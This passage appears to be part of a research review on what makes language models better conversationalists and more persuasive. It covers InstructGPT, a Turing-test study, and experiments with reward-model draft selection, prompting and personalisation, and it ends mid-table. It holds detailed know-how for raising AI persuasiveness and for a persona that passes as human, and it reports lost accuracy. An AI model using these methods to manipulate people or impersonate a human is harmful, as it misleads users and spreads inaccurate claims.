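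Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 135 times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

Part of this advantage came from GPT-3's failure to use abilities it already had. When a user asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. It had learned to continue text, and a list of writing exercises is a plausible continuation. When the researchers added a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. On the Elo scale from the previous section, this reduces its lead from about 300 points to about 155. A better prompt therefore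 removed about half of the lead without extra training.

The training data also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, which contain many questions with easily checked answers. The resulting models did slightly worse than a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' example answers, and raters preferred the full InstructGPT to them in almost 80% of comparisons. People mostly asked the model to write or suggest things, and the public collections contained too few tasks of that kind.

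InstructGPT is weaker evidence about conversation, because only 8.4% of the requests in its training data were for chat, while 45.6% were for stories and other generated text. The results show that training on human feedback can make a model much better at doing what a person asks, but not that it became better at following a long conversation or noticing a misunderstanding.

Some abilities that matter in conversation did depend on model size. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), models had to remove offensive words from a sentence after receiving written feedback. This was a text-editing task, but conversation also involves acting on corrections. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 1.0% with about 350 million parameters to 38.5% with 175 billion. The InstructGPT versions, which were trained to be helpful, scored only 1.6% at the smaller size and 35.6% at the larger.

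### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator had five minutes to message a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human, and the interrogator then decided which one they thought was human.

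The three-party format is harder for the machine than a test with one conversation partner, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. The machine's score is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, the score should be about 50%. To check that interrogators were making a real effort, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

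The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt contained the rules of the game, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play: a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. It also included instructions to keep most replies under five words and leave out full stops.

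| System | Prompt | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. Llama's result is less certain. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because its win rate was not significantly below 50% in either group. But with 108 student games, a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%. The students may have done better than the online workers because they could ask about things that other students on their campus would know.

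The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, and raised Llama's from 38% to 56%. Each model's parameters were the same with either prompt, so the improvement came from how the model used abilities it already had, not from more compute, more training data or a better training method. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and knowledgeable, which can make them easy to recognise, whereas the prompt described a character who was neither. Interrogators were particularly accurate when they judged someone to be human for not knowing something.

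The model still mattered, since the same persona helped GPT-4.5 about twice as much as Llama. GPT-4.5 may have been better at playing the character because of its size, its training or both. The persona may also have suited GPT-4.5 better. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, and this combination performed best.

GPT-4.5 scored 73% with a persona prompt that GPT-4o never received, so comparing that score with GPT-4o's 21% doesn't show how much progress was made between the two models. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 21% and GPT-4.5 scored 36%, and neither did significantly better than ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI system.

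The test measures how well a system passes for a person in a short chat, which is one part of conversational skill. The median game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes. Interrogators most often gave the style of the messages as the reason for their choice, and only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. A model could do well by imitating a bored teenager's writing style and still be poor at comforting someone or explaining a difficult subject. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or a reward for correct answers might make the test harder.

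### GPT-4.5 and emotional understanding

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it presented the model as the result of scaling up pre-training and said it had better emotional understanding, or "EQ". If scale was the cause, this would be an important example of a social skill improving through pre-training alone. OpenAI supported the claim about EQ with testers' preferences between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and a few sample replies.

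This evidence is too weak to establish either the improvement or its cause. Testers may prefer a reply because it is warmer, shorter or more flattering, even if the model understands the user's feelings no better. Sample replies chosen by the developer can't show how often the model responds well. GPT-4.5 also differed from GPT-4o in more than size, because OpenAI used new training techniques with data derived from smaller models. To test the claim about scale, OpenAI would have had to give a smaller model the same post-training and compare the two.

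Jones and Bergen's results give limited outside support to the idea that GPT-4.5 came across as more human than GPT-4o. With the basic prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 50 of 141 games and GPT-4o in 27 of 125. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance if the games are treated as independent, although each interrogator played several. In half of the games, interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or personal experiences, so emotions were also relevant to the test.

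However, Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used several times as much training compute. If scale were the main reason GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 should probably have beaten Llama too. Differences in post-training could have hidden an effect of scale, and a model can seem human without understanding emotions. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.5, but the published evidence does not show that larger-scale pre-training made it more emotionally perceptive.

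### Newer models

The Turing test results are for models from early 2025 and earlier, and newer models could do better or worse. A more capable model might play a human character more convincingly, but stronger safety training might make it less willing to claim to be human. People may also have become better at recognising AI-written messages since then.

More recent human preference data can rank newer models but doesn't show why some rank higher. For example, the fifteen models that people compared in *EIBench* differ in size, data and post-training, so any of these could explain a higher rating.

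Newer models may not be better conversation partners in every respect. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-4o on goals in the role-play tests, but not on relationships. Post-training probably explains some of this, since developers can train a model to complete tasks without training it to get on well with people. This remains a guess without versions of Astra to compare that differ only in size or only in post-training.

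## What makes a model more persuasive, compute or post-training?

Compute and post-training both matter, but a change in post-training can increase a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute does. The evidence comes mainly from two sets of randomised experiments, one on single written messages and the other on conversations. In both, researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and gave open models of many sizes the same general fine-tuning to keep post-training fixed. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin worked on both sets, so the two are not fully independent.

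### Single messages from 24 models

For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 25,982 US adults in spring 2024. They randomly assigned each person one of ten political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Most participants read a message of about 200 words arguing for one side, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then reported how much they agreed with that side.

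Twenty-four models wrote 30 messages each. Two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. The other 22 were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them all on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models did better, by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. For a tenfold increase in parameters, this gives

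1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.3. The researchers describe these returns as diminishing because each further tenfold step takes ten times as many extra parameters. The two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the messages written by people.

The returns may diminish faster than this straight line implies. When the researchers tried other shapes, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top fitted the data somewhat better. It predicts that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would gain less than 1 point and one with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points, while the straight line predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the top of the curve depends on two commercial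 models of unknown size. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, but the S-shaped curve fitted even better when they assumed 1.7 trillion.

### Staying on topic

Much of the larger models' advantage may come from doing what the prompt asks. In the preprint of the same paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the researchers measured this by giving each message one point for mostly correct spelling and grammar, one for being about the right issue, and one for arguing for the right side. GPT-4 did the scoring, after its judgements matched those of human raters 96% of the time in a sample of 200 messages.

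Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasion rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Adjusting for this score shrank the link between model size and persuasion towards zero, and the link was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and the amounts of moral and emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was.

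If this explanation is right, scale helps mainly by making a model write a proper argument instead of confused or off-topic text. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further in this way.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomly assign either a model's size or its ability to stay on topic. Larger models improve in many ways at once, and the three-point score may partly reflect other improvements. A dull argument and an excellent one also get the same score if both are legible, on topic and on the right side. The researchers wrote in the preprint that task completion "appears to account for" larger models' advantage, but in the published paper they wrote more cautiously that it may do so.

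Ordinary differences in fine-tuning data had no clear effect on how persuasive single messages were. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 2 7B, three that they had fine-tuned on different public datasets and one that Meta had trained with its own much more extensive procedure. The versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, but the pilot was too small to rule out modest differences, and none of the datasets was designed to teach persuasion.

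### Conversations with 19 models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the conversation experiments introduced earlier as three UK studies between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political positions. Some people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people.

Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading a message from it, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. In a smaller US study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may also be short-lived. When the UK researchers followed up with participants a month later, the remaining effect was 3.2 points for conversations with GPT-4o and 3.0 for its single messages. They did this follow-up only in their first study,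 before they tested any training for persuasion, so it doesn't show how long the gains from such training last.

To estimate the effect of scale, the researchers compared 17 models without any special training for persuasion.

| Models | Gain for ten times the training compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same fine-tuning | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
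| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the best estimate of what scale contributes, because post-training is held fixed. The slope in the third row is not distinguishable from zero. For example, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by 8.45 points in the second study, although GPT-4o used about 15 times as much training compute, according to outside estimates. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but moved opinion by only 9.05 points in the third study.

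Scale may still make commercial models more persuasive. The interval in the third row is wide and just includes 1.83. Differences in post-training could hide an effect of scale. Errors in the compute estimates could too, because random errors in the horizontal position of points on a graph tend to flatten the line fitted to them. These errors may be large, since the paper's main table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while an appendix table lists it at 1.5 × 10^26, about four times as much. The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025. The next section covers later experiments with newer models and expert human persuaders.

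### The Qwen and Llama families

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences in design and training text. The conversation experiments included seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with the same fine-tuning, all tested on people:

| Model | Training compute (10^21 FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 |
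| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.3 |

A straight line fitted to these seven results rises by about 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is steeper than the average of 1.83 for all the open models. Most of the clear improvement comes between the smallest model and the 7-billion-parameter model. The 72-billion-parameter model gains less than 1 point over the 7-billion one, a difference that could be due to chance, although the 32-billion-parameter model did better than both.

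The Llama models show a similar pattern at larger scales. The persuasive effect was 5.2 points with 8 billion parameters, 8.0 with 70 billion and 8.7 with 405 billion. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about 9 times as much compute and added 2.7 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion took about 6 times as much and added only 0.75 points, a difference that could again be due to chance.

Total compute does not fully determine how persuasive an open model is. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with almost the same amount of compute, but their persuasive effects were 5.2 and 7.4 points. Qwen has more parameters but was trained on less text, which could mean that parameters matter more than the amount of text. In the single-message study, the number of training tokens also predicted persuasion much less well than the number of parameters. But the two models were trained on different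 text as well, so comparing them can't show on its own that parameters matter more.

The researchers also tested Qwen1.5-72B with both their own general fine-tuning and Alibaba's, which allows a comparison of post-training at a fixed size. Alibaba's version moved opinion by 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the other. The 2.4-point difference is larger than the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and nothing suggests that Alibaba was training its model for political persuasion.

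### Why the two accounts of scale fit together

The single-message paper reports sharply diminishing returns to scale, while the conversation paper reports reliable gains. Both papers found roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which can be described either way, as the first section explained.

The two estimates also use different measures of scale. One is a gain of 2.9 points for ten times as many parameters, and the other, for conversations, is a gain of 1.83 points for ten times as much compute. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D stays the same, ten times as many parameters means ten times the compute, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 2.9 points. If D also grows tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase is half as large, about 1.45 points. The estimate for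 conversations lies between these two values, so the two estimates agree reasonably well.

The slopes could still differ because the tasks differ. A 200-word message mainly has to be coherent and on topic, and a model with 7 billion parameters can usually manage that. In a conversation, the model also has to answer unexpected objections and find relevant facts over several turns. Persuasiveness may therefore keep improving up to larger model sizes in conversation than in single messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest.

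It is uncertain whether persuasiveness in conversations will also level off as compute grows. Among the open models with the same fine-tuning, a flexible curve predicted the results somewhat better than a straight line, but the advantage was less than twice its standard error. The small gain from Llama 70B to 405B also hints at levelling off. The straight-line forecast that ten times the compute of today's leading models would add 1.6 points could therefore be too high.

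### Choosing the most persuasive draft

In the second study, the researchers tested two ways of training models specifically to persuade. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study.

The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At every turn of a new conversation, the reward model picked, from at least 12 drafts, the one with the largest predicted effect. This procedure does not change the persuading model's parameters.

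The researchers tested both methods, separately and together, on a small and a large Llama model:

| Training for persuasion | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Llama 3.1 405B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning may have helped less because some participants are easy to persuade. Their opinions can change a lot even when the model argues no better than usual, and imitating those conversations would teach the model little. The reward model compares several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

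The small Llama with the reward model was more persuasive than the large one without it, although the large one had used about 50 times as much training compute. The small model was also about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, it relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. Copying the method would require a good reward model and thousands of conversations with known results to train it on.

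The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points across the second and third studies. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. If the predicted persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 12 drafts is on average about 1.6σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9σ above it. Halving the variation between drafts therefore halves the gain, while going from 12 drafts to 20, as the researchers did in the third study, increases it by only about 15%.

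The gain could be larger if the reward model also chose between persuasion strategies, because the drafts would then vary more. The researchers used the same strategy for every draft within a conversation to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the prompt.

### Prompts, personal information and updates

The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence increased the effect by 2.29 points over the basic prompt. The reward model added almost the same amount to the Llama models, but the prompt required no training.

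Several well-known techniques did worse. Telling stories or saying that other people agree made no difference on average. Appealing to the participant's moral values reduced the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before arguing, reduced it by 1.5 points. These techniques may work better for human persuaders, particularly if people find an AI system less sincere or empathetic.

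Personalisation had a small effect. The researchers gave models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, education and politics. This added 0.43 points on average and at most 1 point with any method. An earlier study of single messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. Such a small effect is easy to miss without a very large sample.

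The largest difference was between two versions of a commercial model, GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, with a 95% interval of 2.91 to 4.09. This figure combines conversations with and without the reward model. Without it, the difference was 3.15 points. The researchers assume that the two versions used the same pre-training compute and differed only in post-training. This is plausible, but people outside OpenAI can't check it or tell which part of the post-training made the difference.

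### Converting the gains into compute

The compute-equivalent gain from the first section, 10^(gain ÷ slope per tenfold increase in compute), expresses these gains as multiples of compute. For the reward model on the open Llama models, the most suitable slope is 1.83, because it comes from open models with the same fine-tuning. The reward model's gain of 2.32 is therefore equivalent to 10^(2.32 ÷ 1.83), or about 19 times the compute. For the other changes, which the researchers tested partly or entirely on commercial models, the table uses the overall slope of 1.59.

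| Change | Gain (points) | Slope used | Equivalent increase in compute | Range if the slope varies across its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 1.59 | 160 times | 44 to 1,900 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.59 | 28 times | 12 to 140 times |
| Reward model on Llama | 2.32 | 1.83 | 19 times | 11 to 43 times |
| Reward model on commercial models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.5 times | 2.0 to 3.9 times |
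| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.59 | 1.9 times | 1.6 to 2.5 times |

The ranges leave out the uncertainty in the gains, which would widen them. Combining the extreme ends of both intervals gives 7 to 86 times for the reward model on Llama and 23 to about 6,600 times for the GPT-4o update. Using the 3.15-point difference measured without the reward model lowers the central estimate for the update from 160 to about 96 times.

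The choice of slope matters even more. The slope for commercial models is too uncertain to use for converting the GPT-4o update into an equivalent increase in compute, though it would seem the natural choice. With a slope of 0.32, the update would be equivalent to almost 90 billion times the compute, and with a slope of zero, no increase in compute could match it.

Even the estimate of 160 times depends on extrapolation. Multiplying the estimated training compute of GPT-4o by 160 gives about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 12 times the largest training run that Epoch AI lists (see the first section). The experiments included no model of that size, so the straight line may not hold there. If the line levels off, matching the update through scale alone would take even more compute, or might be impossible.

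The reward model's gain on Llama is easier to check because the same experiment included a larger Llama model. The large Llama used about 50 times as much training compute as the small one but was only 1.7 points more persuasive, while the reward model added 3.0 points to the small one. The reward model's effect on the small Llama was therefore equivalent to more than a 50-fold increase in compute, well above the estimate of 19 times. Between the two Llama models, persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the average gain of 2.32 points would be equivalent to about 200 times the compute.

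The conversion leaves out the extra computation needed to choose among drafts in every conversation. Writing 12 drafts takes about 12 times as much computation as writing one. For the small Llama, with 8 billion parameters, this is still only about a quarter of what the model with 405 billion needs to write one draft of the same length. But the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, also has to read and score every draft, which could take more computation than writing them. Choosing among drafts may therefore take much less computation than training a larger model if there are only a few conversations, but perhaps not if there are billions. The prompt to use facts and evidence adds no comparable computation, though it makes replies somewhat longer.

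### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think many of these gains have a common explanation, that models persuade by giving people a lot of information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

Prompts that led models to make more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but it is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Using participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims gave similar results.

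The number of claims explains some of the gains better than others. With prompts other than the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9.4 claims per conversation and the August 2024 version made 2.9. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 1.9 of the 3.3 points by which the two versions differed. The reward model led the Llama models to make only 1.15 more claims on average, which would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. It probably also chose replies with better arguments, more relevant facts or a more suitable tone.

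With the information prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model in the third study, but moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and moved opinion by 15.5 points. The quality of the information, or how the model uses it, must therefore matter as well as the number of claims. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone and structure of a model's replies, so the 0.30 points may not be the effect of the claims alone.

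### The loss of accuracy

Another model, a version of GPT-4o with access to web search, rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did so overall.

Scale and the other methods had opposite effects on accuracy. Among open models with the same fine-tuning, a tenfold increase in compute raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points, so larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. By contrast, most of the methods that raised persuasion at a given scale reduced accuracy:

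| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The information prompt lowered accuracy particularly sharply in the newer models. It reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 73% to 45% for Grok 3. Asking for many facts may push a model beyond those it can state reliably.

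False claims do not seem to make these models more persuasive. In one test, the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and possibly slightly less. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either. Inaccuracy is therefore more likely to be a side effect of making many claims. Developers might be able to reduce it without losing much persuasive power, but the experiments did not test a way to do this.

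### Combining the methods

To estimate the effect of combining the methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and personal information used. Participants in these conversations moved by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

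These figures come from paid participants who reported their opinions immediately after the conversation. Outside an experiment, many people might not spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, particularly one that gives them more than 20 facts. The comparisons between methods probably carry over better than the absolute effect sizes, because low interest would reduce the effect of every method, though perhaps not equally.

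## Are newer models more persuasive than older ones and than people?

Experiments up to early 2025 found models and people about equally persuasive on average, while the largest experiments since then have found models clearly more persuasive. Better models probably explain part of this change. But researchers also moved from single messages to conversations, where a model's speed can help it. They rarely tested old and new models under the same conditions.

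### The experiments up to May 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the studies that had compared models directly with human persuaders. Their search ended in May 2025 and produced seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The studies used different opinion scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is approximately

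g ≈ (average for AI − average for people) ÷ standard deviation

The combined value was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, a value of 0.02 would mean that AI led by 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8.

Individual results varied much more than this average suggests, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In some studies, GPT-3 wrote short messages in favour of vaccination, while in another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose particular answers in a quiz. Two of the comparisons measured how persuasive readers thought a message was, which may differ from how much it changed their minds.

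When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones slightly favoured people, and the later ones brought the average difference up to about zero. This shift may not be due to better models, because the format changed at the same time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only wrote single messages in these studies, while the Claude models always held conversations. After a statistical adjustment for format and topic, the GPT-3 models even appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 ones, by 0.22. That is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 results can easily fit noise.

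Anthropic reported a clearer trend in 2024, when it compared generations of its own Claude models on single written arguments. Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and Claude 3 Opus, the newest at the time, was about as persuasive as human writers. The comparison did not separate the effects of size, data and training.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two rounds. The first round, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The models discussed either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and the median conversation had seven turns.

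The researchers measured the share of people who supported the model's side afterwards, compared with a control group. These figures can't be compared with the average changes in agreement in the previous section, because a move from "neutral" to "agree" counts fully here and a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't count.

On immigration, the four models in the first round raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points. A 30-to-60-second campaign-style video of a person arguing for the same policy raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points. The human video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The models' lead on this issue was therefore 3.9 points without the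 adjustment and 7.7 with it.

Campaigns do use short videos, so this comparison is a fair way to estimate what a campaign could gain by switching to chatbots. But it is a poor test of whether models argue better than people, because the typical chatbot in the first round wrote 614 words and answered each participant's objections, which no video can do.

Claude models had the highest average effect in both rounds, and Grok 4 had the lowest in the second round. In the first round, Grok had the lowest effect on immigration but was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

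### Did general capability drive the rise?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. In support of this, an earlier experiment in a similar setting found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human persuasion, whereas the newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements.

The ranking of the models doesn't fit this explanation well. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in the second round, although it has the largest known training run on the Epoch AI list from the first section. xAI had also reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. If general capability or training compute were the main influence on persuasiveness, Grok 4 should have done better. But this is only one model, and its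 post-training may have hidden an effect of scale.

The two rounds can't be compared directly either, because their designs differed. In the first, the chatbot argued for one fixed side, whatever the participant thought. In the second, it always argued against the participant's existing view, and participants could not start out neutral. Grok 4 was tested in both rounds, so its results give a rough idea of how much the new design mattered. On the minimum wage, its effect fell from 12.7 points in the first round to 10.7 in the second.

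Measuring the other models by their lead over Grok 4 removes some of this difference between the rounds:

| Developer | August model | Effect (points) | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Effect (points) | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
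| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | 0 | Grok 4 | 10.7 | 0 |

Relative to Grok, OpenAI's newer models gained 4.8 points, Anthropic's 2.8 and Google's 1.5. Each change has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so only OpenAI's comes close to statistical significance. The calculation also assumes that the new design affected every model equally and that xAI did not change Grok 4 between August and November.

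This is modest evidence that newer models are more persuasive, but it isn't evidence that general capability was the reason, because post-training also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of Google's smaller, faster models, so comparing it with Gemini 3 mixes differences in generation and size.

### A prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT

In both rounds, half of the chatbots received a basic instruction to persuade. The other half received the prompt to use facts and evidence that had worked best in the 2025 conversation experiments. This time it made no difference on average, because it affected the models differently:

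| Model | Basic prompt (points) | Information prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. The losses for OpenAI's models are larger and appeared in both rounds. GPT-5 had the highest effect of all with the basic prompt but the lowest in its round with the information prompt. Claude's first place in the November round therefore depends on averaging over the two prompts.

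To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. A research assistant checked 100 of them, and the assistant's ratings correlated with GPT-5.2's on every strategy. GPT-5 with the basic prompt stood out for suggesting things to do after the chat, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative. Each extra rating point for these suggestions was associated with 0.38 steps more opinion change on the five-point opinion scale. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, while directly rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes.

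The information prompt may have led GPT-5 to replace an effective strategy with a less effective one. But the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps disagreeing, so some of these associations probably arise because the participant's opinion influenced the chatbot's strategy.

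Testing models with a single prompt can therefore give a misleading picture of progress. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the measured persuasiveness of OpenAI's models fell slightly with the information prompt but rose with the basic prompt.

### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison with people. Some of its researchers also worked on the 2025 experiments. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. Participants talked with either an AI system or a human persuader and weren't told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten UK policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age, for a median of 14 minutes.

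The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions in debating. The researchers found their best lay persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. The professional canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

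| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
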